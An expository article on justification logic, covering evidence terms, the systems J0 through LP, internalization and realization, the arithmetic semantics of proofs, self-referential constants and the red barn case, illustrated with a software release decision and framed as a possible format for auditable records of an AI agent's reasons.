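# Justification logic: recording the evidence for a statement, and whether it can check the reasons behind an AI agent's actions

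## How justification logic writes down evidence

Justification logic is a branch of formal logic in which a statement appears together with the evidence for it. Its basic formula, t:F, means "t is a justification for F". F is an ordinary sentence of logic, and t is a justification term, a formal expression that stands for a piece of evidence and shows how smaller pieces of evidence combine to form it. The logician Sergei Artemov presented the first such system, the Logic of Proofs (LP), in 1994 for reasoning about mathematical proofs. Philosophers and computer scientists later used the notation for other kinds of evidence, such as perception and sensor readings. The notation is also a candidate format for the records an AI agent would need to leave so that others could check the reasons for its actions.

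### Possible worlds and the missing reason

Justification logic takes much of its apparatus from epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, which goes back at least to G. H. von Wright and Jaakko Hintikka in the 1950s and 1960s. Its central idea is the possible world, a complete way things might be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, an agent knows F when F is true in all the worlds the agent considers possible given its current information. Suppose an engineer is deciding whether to release a new version of a program to users. She knows that the tests passed if they passed in every world compatible with what she has seen. If a test failed in even one of those worlds, she does not know that they all passed.

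Logicians write "the agent knows F" as □F (the symbol is a "box"), and they have several systems of rules for it. The weakest standard one, K, starts from classical propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", with its rule of modus ponens, by which G follows from F and F→G. K adds the axiom □(F→G) → (□F→□G), so an agent who knows an implication and its first half also knows its second half. It also adds the rule of necessitation, by which □F is a theorem whenever F is. The system T adds to K the axiom □F→F (what the agent knows is true). K4 instead adds □F→□□F (an agent who knows something knows that it knows it), and S4 adds both.

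Philosophers since Plato have often described knowledge as justified true belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011, revised 2024), Artemov, Melvin Fitting and Thomas Studer point out that epistemic logic covers only two of the three parts. The possible worlds represent belief, and the axiom □F→F supplies truth, but nothing in the formalism represents the justification. In their example, someone who claims to know that Abraham Lincoln was tall will mention books and photographs when asked how they know. Nobody would answer that Lincoln was tall in all situations compatible with their knowledge. The engineer, likewise, would open the test log. The difference is partly one of quantifiers, because □F is a claim about all worlds, whereas the ordinary answer to "how do you know?" gives one particular thing that supports F.

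A second problem with the box is that, by the axiom K, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, which is false of any real agent. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. In their 2019 book *Justification Logic*, Artemov and Fitting replace the claim with a milder one, that there are reasons for the consequences of what we know and these reasons are more complicated than the ones we began with. The agent is still just as ideal, because the logic supplies a reason for every consequence, however remote. But a remote consequence now visibly has a long reason attached to it.

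### Terms and the axioms of J0

Justification terms begin with variables x, y, z, which stand for unspecified evidence, and constants a, b, c, which stand for evidence that nobody analyses further. If s and t are terms, the operations "application" and "sum" give the larger terms s·t and s+t, and some systems also have "proof checker", which gives !t. Formulas are those of propositional logic plus justification assertions t:F, for any term t and formula F. Since t:F is itself a formula, another term u can justify it, and u:(t:F) means that u is evidence that t is evidence for F.

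The basic system, J0, has the axioms of classical propositional logic, modus ponens as its only rule, and these axioms for terms:

- Application: s:(F→G) → (t:F → [s·t]:G)
- Sum: s:F → [s+t]:F, and s:F → [t+s]:F

Application is the axiom of K with the evidence written in. If s is evidence that F implies G, and t is evidence for F, then s·t is evidence for G, and the term records both pieces of evidence and their order. Sum combines evidence, so s+t is evidence for anything that either s or t supports alone. The encyclopedia entry compares s and t to two volumes of an encyclopedia. If one volume contains enough to establish F, so does the two-volume set.

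J0 alone cannot prove any formula of the form t:F. *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications* (2017) provides models that show why. They interpret each term as the set of formulas it justifies, so t:F is true exactly when F belongs to the set for t. In the model where all these sets are empty, every assertion t:F is false. The application and sum axioms remain true, because each is an implication whose first part is false, and modus ponens never leads from true formulas to a false one. Since t:F is false in this model, it cannot be a theorem. The encyclopedia entry describes J0 as the logic of an "absolutely skeptical" agent. Such an agent can still draw conclusions of the form "if x:A and y:B, then t:F", which are enough for a good deal of practical record-keeping.

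### Constants, truth and checking

To get beyond conditional conclusions, the agent must accept something as justified at the outset. In justification logic that something is the logical axioms. A constant specification is a list of formulas c:A, where A is an axiom and c is the constant that serves as its evidence. The list may also contain further layers such as e₂:(e₁:A), in which a second constant is evidence for the claim about the first. Whenever it contains a layered formula, it must contain the layers beneath. Four kinds come up often:

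- An empty specification gives J0 again.
- A finite one contains finitely many formulas. This is enough for any particular derivation, which can only mention finitely many constants.
- An axiomatically appropriate one has a constant for every axiom, and a further constant for every formula that the specification itself contributes.
- The total one lets every constant justify every axiom, at every layer.

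The choice of specification changes what the agent can prove. *Intuitionistic Justification Logic, Semantically* (2026) observes that the same axioms give rise to many logics, one for each specification, whereas elsewhere in logic a set of axioms fixes one logic. J0 with the total specification is the system J.

Two optional axioms extend J. One is factivity, t:F → F, which means that any statement with a justification is true. This clearly holds for mathematical proofs, since a false statement cannot have a proof. It is a strong assumption for everyday evidence, and the basic systems leave it out so that they can represent reasons that support a claim without establishing that it is true. Fitting (2018) notes in *What Are Justification Logics?* that, with factivity, no agent can have justifications for both X and not-X, because both would then be true. Without factivity, an agent can have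 both.

The other axiom is positive introspection, t:F → !t:(t:F). If t is evidence for F, then !t is evidence that t supports F. The encyclopedia's examples of !t are a referee's report certifying that the proof in a paper is correct, and the output of a computer program that has verified a formal proof. The axiom provides nothing when t is not evidence for F. Eric Pacuit and Natalia Rubtsova each studied an operation "?" to fill this gap, where ?t would justify the claim that t is not evidence for F, for every F that t fails to support. According to the encyclopedia, no such operation exists for mathematical proofs, because a single proof ?t would have to establish infinitely many negative claims.

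The four main systems then line up with the four modal ones:

| System | What it adds to J0 | Modal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| J | Constants for all axioms | K |
| JT | Constants for all axioms, factivity | T |
| J4 | Constants for all axioms, positive introspection | K4 |
| LP | Constants for all axioms, factivity, positive introspection | S4 |

In each extended system, the constants also serve as evidence for the added axioms. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* (2014) calls LP "JT4" to match the other systems' names. It is simple to check that replacing every term in a theorem of LP with a box gives a theorem of S4. The application axiom, for instance, becomes the axiom of K. The converse, that every theorem of S4 comes from some theorem of LP in this way, is much harder to prove, and it was central to Artemov's original project on mathematical proofs.

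### Every theorem has a term

Constants cover only axioms, but justification logic needs no separate rule for the other theorems. If the constant specification is axiomatically appropriate, for every theorem F there is a term p such that p:F is also a theorem. Logicians call this property internalization. The proof goes through a derivation of F from top to bottom and assigns a term to each line.

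1. Suppose the line is an axiom A. The specification contains c:A for some constant c, so the line gets the term c.
2. Suppose the line is itself a member of the specification, such as c:A. An appropriate specification also contains d:(c:A) for some constant d, so the line gets d.
3. Suppose the line is G, and modus ponens produced it from two earlier lines, F→G and F. Those lines already have terms, say s and t, so that s:(F→G) and t:F are theorems. By the application axiom [s·t]:G is a theorem too, and the line gets s·t.

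Every line of a derivation falls under one of these cases, so the last line also gets a term. At the second step, LP needs only one layer of constants. Positive introspection turns c:A into !c:(c:A), as *Algebraic Semantics for the Logic of Proofs* (2021) explains, so the checker operation ! supplies the remaining layers.

A small case shows what comes out. The formula P→P looks too obvious to need a proof, but in a common axiom system for propositional logic it takes three axioms:

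- a:(P → ((P→P) → P))
- b:((P → ((P→P) → P)) → ((P → (P→P)) → (P→P)))
- c:(P → (P→P))

The constant b is evidence for an implication, and a is evidence for its first half, so b·a is evidence for the second half, (P → (P→P)) → (P→P). The constant c is evidence for the first half of that formula, so applying b·a to c gives [(b·a)·c]:(P→P). Anyone who has the constant specification can reconstruct the derivation from this term. The term contains three constants and two applications, so the derivation used three axioms and applied modus ponens twice, in the order fixed by the brackets. Artemov (1998), in *Unified Semantics for Modality and λ-terms via Proof Polynomials*, calls such a term a "blueprint" of the derivation.

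Particular decisions rest on facts, so recording why one was right takes more than theorems of pure logic. A more useful result for this purpose is what Artemov calls the Lifting Lemma, which generalizes internalization to derivations with hypotheses. If F follows from A₁, …, Aₙ, then there is a term t, built from variables x₁, …, xₙ and constants, such that t:F follows from x₁:A₁, …, xₙ:Aₙ. Evidence for each of the premises therefore yields evidence for the conclusion, and the derivation shows how to construct it. The proof is the one above with one more case, in which a line that is the hypothesis Aᵢ gets the variable xᵢ.

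Only the lines of a derivation that lead to the conclusion contribute to the term, so a premise that plays no part in the derivation does not appear in it. But the term follows the derivation that somebody actually carried out, including any detours. With a constant c for the axiom P→(Q→P), and evidence x for P and y for Q, one can derive [(c·x)·y]:P, where the term includes y even though x alone would have been enough.

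### A log entry and a release rule

The engineer's decision can serve as an example. Let P be "the tests passed" and R be "the team may release this version". Let x stand for the log entry showing that the tests passed, and r for the team's rule that passing the tests permits release. The derivation follows.

1. r:(P→R) (hypothesis: the rule is evidence that passing permits release)
2. x:P (hypothesis: the log entry is evidence that the tests passed)
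3. r:(P→R) → (x:P → [r·x]:R) (application axiom)
4. x:P → [r·x]:R (modus ponens, from 1 and 3)
5. [r·x]:R (modus ponens, from 2 and 4)

In an ordinary epistemic logic, the derivation would end with □R, "the agent knows that the team may release". Line 5 also records that the permission comes from applying this rule to this log entry, so someone who doubts the decision can look up both.

J0 is sufficient for these five lines. J4 and LP also have the checker, and with it the derivation can go on:

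6. [r·x]:R → !(r·x):([r·x]:R) (positive introspection)
7. !(r·x):([r·x]:R) (modus ponens, from 5 and 6)

Line 7 provides a certificate for the claim that r·x is evidence for R. The certificate does not involve running the tests again, and it depends on the same two hypotheses as line 5.

The term !(r·x) shows little about how to do the checking, but the Lifting Lemma yields a more detailed certificate for the same claim. Let c be the constant for the application axiom at line 3. By positive introspection, !r is evidence for line 1 and !x is evidence for line 2. Applying c to !r and the result to !x gives [(c·!r)·!x]:([r·x]:R). This term divides the check into three parts, which are confirming that r is evidence for the rule, that x is evidence for the test result, and that the step combining them is an instance of the application axiom.

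Both x and r are variables, and lines 1 and 2 are hypotheses. Constants justify logical axioms, and neither the log entry nor the team's rule is an axiom. The team takes "a passed test permits release" for granted, but it is a policy that the team could change tomorrow. *Semirings of Evidence* (2023) describes terms with variables as justifying derivations from assumptions, which is how they are used here. A program can verify that line 5 follows from lines 1 and 2, but not that those two lines are correct, which is up to whoever keeps the log and writes the rules.

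Factivity makes this dependence easy to overlook. In JT or LP, line 5 implies R, so the engineer could conclude that the team may release. But x:P also implies P in those systems, so anyone who writes line 2 has already assumed that the log is right, and the conclusion is no safer than that assumption. J4 seems the better choice for a log that might contain mistakes, because it has the checker but doesn't require a statement to be true whenever there is evidence for it.

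Constants are needed when a derivation has to use a logical axiom to rearrange statements. Suppose the rule also requires approval by a reviewer. Let Q be "a reviewer approved", with the signed review y as evidence. If the rule has the form P→(Q→R), with q as its evidence, two applications give [(q·x)·y]:R without a constant. If the rule has the form (P∧Q)→R, again with q as its evidence, the agent first needs evidence for P∧Q, which neither x nor y provides alone. A constant c for the axiom P→(Q→(P∧Q)) gives [(c·x)·y]:(P∧Q), and the final evidence for R is q·((c·x)·y). An agent with the empty constant specification can therefore derive evidence for R from the first form of the rule but not from the second, although the two forms are logically equivalent.

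Justification terms are sensitive to how a formula is worded. Even x:P does not imply x:(P∧P). Artemov and Fitting explain that evidence for the longer formula may well involve x, but should also involve the fact that repeating a statement adds nothing. In modal logic, □F and □G are equivalent whenever F and G are, which is absurd for real knowledge when F is a trivial tautology and G is an astronomically long one. Justification logic avoids this absurdity, but it needs a separate step for every harmless reformulation.

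### What the sum leaves out

None of the derivations so far used the sum, which is needed when two routes lead to the same conclusion and one term must cover both. Suppose the team also accepts a manager's waiver in place of the tests. Let W be "a manager waived the tests", w the evidence for it, and v the evidence for the rule W→R. If x:P holds, then [r·x]:R follows, and one sum axiom gives [r·x + v·w]:R. If w:W holds, then [v·w]:R follows, and the other sum axiom gives the same result. So [r·x + v·w]:R follows from "x:P or w:W", even for someone who does not know which of the two holds. This derivation adapts one in *Some More Technical Matters*, a supplement to the main entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

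An auditor cannot tell from the pooled term whether a release followed passing tests or only a manager's word, though these are very different events. The same problem arises in simpler cases. Suppose y and z are logs from two test machines. If y is evidence for P, then so is y+z, whatever z contains, even if it is the log of an unrelated program. Someone who sees only [y+z]:P cannot tell whether only y supports P, only z does, or each does on its own.

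The axioms let us derive [y+z]:P from y:P, but not the reverse. In models that interpret terms as sets of formulas, the set for y+z must include every formula in the sets for y and z, but it may contain others. So J0 has models in which [y+z]:P is true while y:P and z:P are both false. The obvious remedy is to store the separate assertions, such as [r·x]:R, alongside the pooled one, but the logic doesn't require this.

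A larger limit is that justification logic, as Artemov, Fitting and Studer write, does not directly analyse what it means for t to justify F. It gives axioms for how justifications combine, much as classical logic gives a truth table for "or" without examining any particular disjunction. Its models include an evidence function that specifies which terms are admissible evidence for which formulas, but whoever builds the model chooses this function, subject to a few conditions that match the axioms. The engineer's derivation of [r·x]:R depends on line 2, x:P, and is the same whether x is the log of this version, the log of last month's version, or a file that somebody has edited by hand.

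## Mathematical proofs as evidence

The engineer's derivation could not show whether the log entry x was evidence that the tests passed, but a program can check whether a fully written-out formal proof follows the rules. Proofs were also the first kind of evidence that justification logic described. The logic came out of logicians' efforts, from the 1930s to the 1990s, to define exactly what it means for a statement to be true because there is a proof of it.

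### Truth as the existence of a proof

L. E. J. Brouwer, the founder of intuitionism, held that a mathematical statement is true when there is a proof of it. As Artemov (2007) recounts in *On Two Models of Provability*, Arend Heyting proposed axioms for this view in 1930, and between 1931 and 1934 he and Andrei Kolmogorov described what counts as a proof of each kind of statement. Logicians now call their description the Brouwer-Heyting-Kolmogorov (BHK) account:

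- For A∧B, one needs proofs of both A and B.
- For A∨B, a proof of either one is enough.
- For A→B, one needs a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- Nothing proves the contradiction ⊥, and ¬A is short for A→⊥.

On this account, "A or not A" is not a law of logic. To assert it about an open conjecture, a mathematician would need a proof or a refutation of the conjecture, and has neither. The account treats proofs as objects that one can combine, much as application combines justifications in justification logic. But it does not specify what the proofs are. They can hardly be proofs in Heyting's own system, because the account is supposed to explain that system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kolmogorov suggested that they come from classical mathematics, where "A or not A" always holds.

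In 1933 Kurt Gödel tried to make the intuitionistic idea of truth as provability precise with the modal logic S4, reading □F as "F is provable". He translated each intuitionistic formula into S4 by putting a box in front of every part of it. "A or not A" becomes □(□A∨□¬□A), which means roughly that either A is provable or it is provable that A is not. S4 does not prove this formula, just as intuitionistic logic does not prove "A or not A". Gödel's work, together with later work by J. C. C. McKinsey and Alfred Tarski, showed that intuitionistic propositional logic proves a formula if and only if S4 proves its translation. It did not yet show that the box of S4 could stand for provability in an actual mathematical theory.

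### Why "provable" is the wrong reading of the box

Suppose □F means "F is provable in T", where T is a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. One instance of the S4 axiom □F→F is □⊥→⊥. This is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which means that T does not prove a contradiction. By the rule of necessitation, □(□⊥→⊥) is also a theorem of S4, which means that T proves its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent theory like PA, and Gödel himself pointed out the conflict.

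His paper therefore left two problems. One was to find the correct modal logic for "provable in PA", which Robert Solovay did in 1976. That logic, called GL, drops □F→F and has an axiom based on Löb's theorem instead. The other problem was to explain what the box of S4 means, since S4 was, in Artemov's phrase, "a provability calculus without a provability semantics".

In arithmetic, every formula and every proof has a code number, and Proof(n, F) is a statement about numbers which means that n codes a proof of F. "F is provable" then becomes "there is a number x such that Proof(x, F)". Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot in general conclude F from this, because "there is" does not guarantee that x is an ordinary number. PA's axioms also hold in nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and an x of that kind need not code an actual derivation.

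If a specific number n takes the place of x, the difficulty disappears, and PA proves Proof(n, F)→F for every n and F:

- If n does code a proof of F, then PA proves F, and so it also proves the weaker statement Proof(n, F)→F.
- If n does not code a proof of F, then PA can establish this by a finite calculation. It proves ¬Proof(n, F), and the implication follows because its first half is false.

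When F is the contradiction 0=1, this means that PA proves "0 does not code a proof of 0=1", "1 does not code a proof of 0=1", and so on for each number. Unless PA is inconsistent, it cannot prove the single statement that no number codes such a proof. So PA proves factivity for each proof that someone can write down, but not when the statement says only that some proof exists.

Gödel suggested a solution in a lecture in Vienna in 1938. He proposed interpreting S4 through statements of the form "t is a proof of F", but did not give a complete set of principles for them. The lecture was not published until 1995. By then Artemov had independently developed a logic of such statements, called LP. He presented it at a seminar in Amsterdam and a conference in Münster in 1994, and gave complete proofs of its main theorems in a technical report the following year.

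### What t:F means in arithmetic

To interpret LP in arithmetic, one assigns an arithmetical sentence to each sentence letter and the code of a proof to each variable and constant. The formula t:F then means that the number for t codes a proof of the sentence for F. The three operations on terms become computable functions on these codes. They are easiest to understand if a proof is a list of formulas that counts as a proof of every formula in the list:

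- For s·t, the function looks for implications F→G in the list s whose first half F is in the list t. It joins the lists and adds each G that follows.
- For s+t, it joins the two lists.
- For !t, it writes a new proof that contains the statement "t codes a proof of F" for each F in the list t. Since the list is finite, so is the new proof.

Artemov proved that, with a given constant specification, LP proves a formula if and only if PA proves every interpretation of it that makes the specification true. LP therefore includes every general principle about proofs in PA that its language can express. Evan Goris later proved a similar result for a much weaker arithmetic, in which the operations on proofs take only polynomial time.

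For mathematical proofs, a checker can verify even the basic evidence. Given the number for x and the sentence for P, a program can decide whether x:P holds. This still requires trust in the axioms of PA, the checking program, and whoever translated the informal claim into a formal sentence. The checker also needs the coded proof, because a term such as a·x shows that the argument used x but doesn't give the contents of x.

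### The realization theorem

The realization theorem is the hard direction of the correspondence between LP and S4. It shows that one can replace each box in any theorem of S4 with a term to get a theorem of LP. This completes the work Gödel began in 1933. A theorem of intuitionistic logic translates into a theorem of S4 and then into a theorem of LP, which is a true statement about proofs in classical arithmetic.

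The formula □A∨□B→□(A∨B) means that if A is provable or B is provable, then A∨B is provable. The table shows its derivation in S4 beside the corresponding derivation in LP, where the constants a and b justify the axioms A→A∨B and B→A∨B.

| Step | S4 | LP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □(A→A∨B) | a:(A→A∨B) |
| 2 | □A→□(A∨B) | x:A→[a·x]:(A∨B) |
| 3 | | [a·x]:(A∨B)→[a·x+b·y]:(A∨B) |
| 4 | | x:A→[a·x+b·y]:(A∨B) |
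| 5 | □(B→A∨B) | b:(B→A∨B) |
| 6 | □B→□(A∨B) | y:B→[b·y]:(A∨B) |
| 7 | | [b·y]:(A∨B)→[a·x+b·y]:(A∨B) |
| 8 | | y:B→[a·x+b·y]:(A∨B) |
| 9 | □A∨□B→□(A∨B) | x:A∨y:B→[a·x+b·y]:(A∨B) |

Steps 1 and 5 use necessitation in S4 and the constant specification in LP. Steps 2 and 6 follow by the K axiom in S4 and by the application axiom in LP. The S4 derivation can then go straight to step 9, because steps 2 and 6 have the same conclusion, □(A∨B). In LP their conclusions differ, since a·x and b·y are different proofs of A∨B. Steps 3 and 7 are sum axioms, which turn each of these proofs into the pooled proof a·x+b·y. Steps 4 and 8 chain the implications together, and step 9 combines the two cases.

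In the release example, the sum was a weakness because it hid whether the team had relied on tests or on a waiver. The theorem needs the sum, though, because a single box in S4 can cover two different proofs. Vladimir Krupski studied a version of LP in which each proof proves only one formula, so it has no sum. Artemov notes that this version has valid principles that no ordinary modal logic can accommodate. For example, a proof of ⊤, a trivially true formula, is never a proof of ⊤∧⊤. Replacing the proof terms with boxes would turn this principle into the claim that if ⊤ is provable, then ⊤∧⊤ is not.

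The boxes in □A and □B became variables, whereas the box in □(A∨B) became a compound term, because of their positions in the formula. Marin and Padhiar (2025), in *Justification Logic for Intuitionistic Modal Logic (Extended Technical Report)*, call a position positive if it lies within the left side of an even number of implications, and negative otherwise. Here □A and □B are in negative positions and □(A∨B) is in a positive one.

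A box in negative position expresses the assumption that some proof exists. "If there is a proof of A, then C" means "for any x, if x is a proof of A, then C", so the box becomes a variable that could stand for any proof. A fixed term there would give a weaker theorem, about one particular proof of A. A box in positive position expresses the claim that a proof exists, and its term shows how to construct one from the assumed proofs. The realized theorem therefore describes a procedure that takes x and y as inputs and returns a·x+b·y.

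Artemov's example, □A∨□B→□(□A∨B), also needs the proof checker. Its realization is x:A∨y:B → [a·!x+b·y]:(x:A∨B), where a now justifies x:A→(x:A∨B) and b justifies B→(x:A∨B). If x proves A, then !x proves x:A, and applying a to !x gives a proof of x:A∨B. The box in front of the second A is in positive position, so its term may depend on the inputs, and here it is x.

### How the algorithms find the terms

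Artemov's proof of the realization theorem is an algorithm that finds the terms. It works on a derivation in a sequent calculus, a kind of proof system that Gerhard Gentzen introduced. Each line has the form Γ⇒Δ and means that if all the formulas in Γ hold, then at least one in Δ does. Mathematicians ordinarily prove lemmas and then use them, and the "cut" rule represents this step in a sequent calculus. From Γ⇒L and L⇒G it derives Γ⇒G, which omits the lemma L.

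The algorithm needs a derivation without cuts, in which every formula is part of the final theorem. Each box then has a descendant in the theorem, and all boxes with the same descendant are in the same kind of position. A cut introduces a lemma that occurs on the right of the arrow in one premise and on the left in the other. The lemma's boxes would have to be both variables and compound terms, and they would have no descendants in the theorem to guide the choice.

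The algorithm starts from a cut-free derivation and assigns a separate variable to each negative box of the theorem. It assigns each positive box a sum with one empty slot for every place where the derivation introduces that box, and then fills the slots. In K, the rule that introduces boxes goes from C₁, …, Cₙ⇒B to □C₁, …, □Cₙ⇒□B. The Lifting Lemma does the same with terms in place of boxes. In the worked example, the derivation introduces the box of □(A∨B) twice, once for A and once for B, so the sum has two slots, which lifting fills with a·x and b·y.

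The first algorithms could take exponential time. Vladimir Brezhnev and Roman Kuznets later found one that runs in time polynomial in the size of the cut-free derivation, and Artemov reports that the length of the terms can be kept at most quadratic in that size. These bounds apply after lemmas have been removed, and removing them can make a derivation much longer.

Fitting gave another proof of the realization theorem, using models instead of derivations. Such methods work for more logics but may not construct the terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of S4.2, an extension of S4 that has a realization theorem, although nobody knows whether that theorem can be proved constructively. For a theorem of S4.2, we would know that suitable terms exist but have no better way to find them than a search.

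### Constants that refer to themselves

Filling the slots can make the terms circular. A constant may justify an axiom that contains an empty slot, and the algorithm may later fill that slot with a term containing the same constant. The specification then includes an entry of the form c:A(c), in which c justifies an axiom that contains c.

Kuznets (2009), in *Self-Referential Justifications in Epistemic Logic*, asked whether such entries are avoidable. They look suspicious because, under the standard coding, a proof in PA has a larger code than any part of the statement it proves, so it cannot occur in that statement. But a general pattern of argument can apply to itself. For example, the usual proof of F→F works for any F, even one that mentions this proof.

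His test case is ¬□¬(P→□P), a theorem of S4. It means that an agent cannot know that "P implies that I know P" is false. An implication is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, so an agent that knew this would know P and also know that it does not know P. But whatever is known is true, so the agent would not know P, which is a contradiction.

To realize this theorem in LP, let x replace the outer box, which is in negative position, and let c·x replace the inner one. The constant c has to justify ¬(P→Q)→P, where Q is the formula [c·x]:P. If the system counts this harmless law as an axiom, the derivation is short:

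1. c:(¬(P→[c·x]:P) → P) (constant specification)
2. x:¬(P→[c·x]:P) → [c·x]:P (from 1, by application)
3. x:¬(P→[c·x]:P) → ¬(P→[c·x]:P) (factivity)
4. x:¬(P→[c·x]:P) → ¬[c·x]:P (from 3, since a false implication has a false second half)
5. ¬x:¬(P→[c·x]:P) (from 2 and 4, which contradict each other if x:¬(P→[c·x]:P) holds)

In line 1, c occurs in the axiom that it justifies. Kuznets proved that no other choice of terms avoids this. If no constant refers to itself, then for any two terms that replace the boxes, he constructs a single-world model in which the resulting formula is false. P is true in that world, and the outer term is admissible evidence for its formula, but the inner term is not admissible evidence for P. The same argument applies to T and to D4, which is K4 with the axiom that nobody believes a contradiction. A related formula gives the result for K4.

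K does not need self-reference, and neither does D, which adds only the axiom about contradictions to K. For these logics, Kuznets assigns a level to every constant and variable and allows c:A only if the level of c is higher than that of anything in A. The realization procedure still works under this restriction because each use of a modal rule in K and D adds one layer of boxes to the formulas it acts on, so the levels can be assigned to match these layers.

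So a constant specification that is adequate for all of S4 cannot be a list in which each entry mentions only constants from earlier entries. This seems a small obstacle to keeping records, because most simple derivations never need an entry that breaks this order. The constants in the release example and in □A∨□B→□(A∨B) all justify axioms that do not mention them.

### Proofs as programs

Typed programming languages also use the notation t:F, to mean that the program t has type F. A program of type A→B takes an input of type A and returns an output of type B. By the BHK account, such a program is also a proof of A→B. This match between programs and proofs is called the Curry-Howard correspondence. Under it, the application s·t means running the program s on the input t.

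The term (b·a)·c for P→P, from the discussion of internalization, is for example a program in combinatory logic, a very small programming language whose basic instructions are k and s. The instruction k takes two inputs and returns the first. The instruction s takes f, g and x, and applies f(x) to g(x). The types of k and s are the axiom schemes used in the derivation of P→P. In the term, a and c are instances of k and b is an instance of s, so the program is (s·k)·k. Given an input z, it applies k(z) to k(z), which returns z. The record of the derivation is therefore a program that returns its input unchanged.

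Artemov describes the Curry-Howard correspondence as a special case of internalization in which no formula contains terms. In an ordinary typed language, "t has type F" is a remark about a program and cannot be part of a type. In LP it is a formula, so it can be denied, assumed, or justified by a further term. Artemov designed an extension of combinatory logic that also allows this, and informally interpreted its new instructions as programs. Factivity corresponds to an instruction that takes the name of a program and returns the program, and positive introspection corresponds to one that takes a program and returns its code.

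### Intuitionistic, first-order and lambda-calculus versions

Recent work has tested how much of this depends on classical propositional logic. In classical modal logic, "possibly F" (◇F) is just ¬□¬F, but in intuitionistic logic it is a separate notion and needs its own terms. Marin and Padhiar call these terms "satisfiers", and μ:A means roughly that the satisfier μ is a model in which A is true. They prove a realization theorem for the intuitionistic counterparts of K, T, K4 and S4, using cut-free derivations in a more elaborate calculus of nested sequents.

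*Intuitionistic Justification Logic, Semantically* uses models to obtain realization for the counterpart of K. The Lifting Lemma also holds there, and the worked example holds for any number of alternatives. For any terms t₁, …, tₙ and formulas A₁, …, Aₙ, "t₁:A₁ or … or tₙ:Aₙ" implies that a single term justifies A₁∨…∨Aₙ.

The arithmetic meaning is harder to carry over to an intuitionistic version. The natural theory there is Heyting arithmetic, the intuitionistic counterpart of PA, and a logic of its proofs needs axioms that LP lacks. When satisfiers are included, reading terms as proofs is only a guide to intuition, since nobody has yet justified it with a theorem like Artemov's for PA.

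First-order logic adds "for all" and "there is" over individual objects, which most of mathematics requires. Artemov and Tatiana Yavorskaya proved that, under the arithmetic semantics, the first-order logic of proofs is not recursively enumerable, which means that no program can list all its valid principles. It therefore has no complete set of axioms that a program could check, whereas LP's axioms are complete for the propositional case. Rostislav Yavorsky proved the same for LP with quantifiers over proofs.

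*Justification Logic of the Lambda Calculus* (Ghilezan and Padhiar, 2026) uses programs from the typed lambda calculus as terms. In this calculus, λx.t is the program that takes an input x and returns t. The logic is intuitionistic and covers only "and", "if … then" and justification assertions. It has no sum, and it needs no constants because λ can build a term for each axiom. Internalization and the Lifting Lemma hold, and cuts can be removed from proofs in the logic's sequent calculus.

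But the new rule for λ has the surprising consequence that A→x:A is a theorem for every variable x. If x:A→t:B holds, the rule gives [λx.t]:(A→B). Positive introspection provides x:A→!x:(x:A), so the rule yields [λx.!x]:(A→x:A), and A→x:A follows by factivity. Ghilezan and Padhiar interpret this as showing that a variable can have any formula as its type, which is natural for programs.

It makes the logic poorly suited to recording evidence about particular facts. Factivity already gives x:A→A, so x:A and A are now equivalent. If the engineer's x stood for the test log, x would be evidence for every true statement, even those unrelated to the tests. The logic also loses its sensitivity to wording. In LP, x:P does not imply x:(P∧P), but here it does, because x:P implies P, P implies P∧P, and P∧P implies x:(P∧P).

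## The red barn: two reasons for one belief

A program can decide whether a formal proof supports its conclusion. Perception is less secure, because someone can look at a thing and be right about it only by luck. Philosophers test theories of knowledge on cases like this. The case that justification logicians discuss most is the red barn, a story from Alvin Goldman and Saul Kripke in which a driver has two reasons for the same belief and only one of them seems to give him knowledge.

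### The driver among the fakes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes its version of the story from a 2005 essay by the philosopher Fred Dretske. A man is driving through an area where, unknown to him, some of the barns are papier-mâché fakes. He looks at a real barn and believes that it is a barn. He would have believed the same thing in front of a fake, so it seems wrong to say that he knows it is a barn.

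Now suppose that the object is red and that none of the nearby fakes are. The driver notices the colour and believes that the object is a red barn. No nearby fake could have given him that impression, so this belief seems to be knowledge. He then appears to know that the object is a red barn without knowing that it is a barn, even though the first claim implies the second. Dretske's version calls this "an embarrassment".

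The story threatens epistemic closure, which is the K axiom read as a claim about knowledge: someone who knows F→G and F also knows G. Let B be "the object is a barn" and R be "the object is red". The encyclopedia's modal version reads □ as belief and then marks, from outside the logic, which beliefs are knowledge:

1. □B (belief, but not knowledge)
2. □(B∧R) (knowledge)
3. □(B∧R→B) (knowledge of a logical truth)

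Applying the K axiom to lines 2 and 3 gives □B, which is line 1 again. Lines 2 and 3 are knowledge, so closure implies that this belief is knowledge too, but in the story it is not. The modal language has only one formula for "the driver believes that it is a barn", so both verdicts apply to the same formula. The story therefore looks like a counterexample to closure when it is formalized this way.

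### The derivation with the reasons written in

In justification logic, t:F can mean "the driver believes F for reason t". Let u be his reason for believing that the object is a barn, v his reason for believing that it is a red barn, and a the constant for the logical truth that a red barn is a barn.

1. u:B (assumption)
2. v:(B∧R) (assumption)
3. a:(B∧R→B) (constant specification)
4. a:(B∧R→B) → (v:(B∧R) → [a·v]:B) (application axiom)
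5. v:(B∧R) → [a·v]:B (modus ponens, from 3 and 4)
6. [a·v]:B (modus ponens, from 2 and 5)

The belief that the object is a barn now appears twice, at line 1 with the reason u and at line 6 with the reason a·v. The derivation of line 6 doesn't use line 1. Our doubt about the driver concerns u:B, whereas closure concerns [a·v]:B, so the two no longer conflict. Before the driver noticed the colour, he had only the reason u and did not know that the object was a barn. Once he has noticed the colour, he does know, because he saw a red barn.

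The application axiom shows that a·v is a reason to believe B, but not that this reason is good enough for knowledge. That requires the further principle that applying one knowledge-giving reason to another produces a third. *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications* makes this principle part of a definition. Its models contain a set of "knowledge-producing" terms, which must include every constant and every application of one member to another, so if v is in the set, a·v is too. A philosopher who rejects closure could reject this requirement and still accept all six lines. The derivation shows that one can accept the story without giving up closure, but it doesn't show that closure is true.

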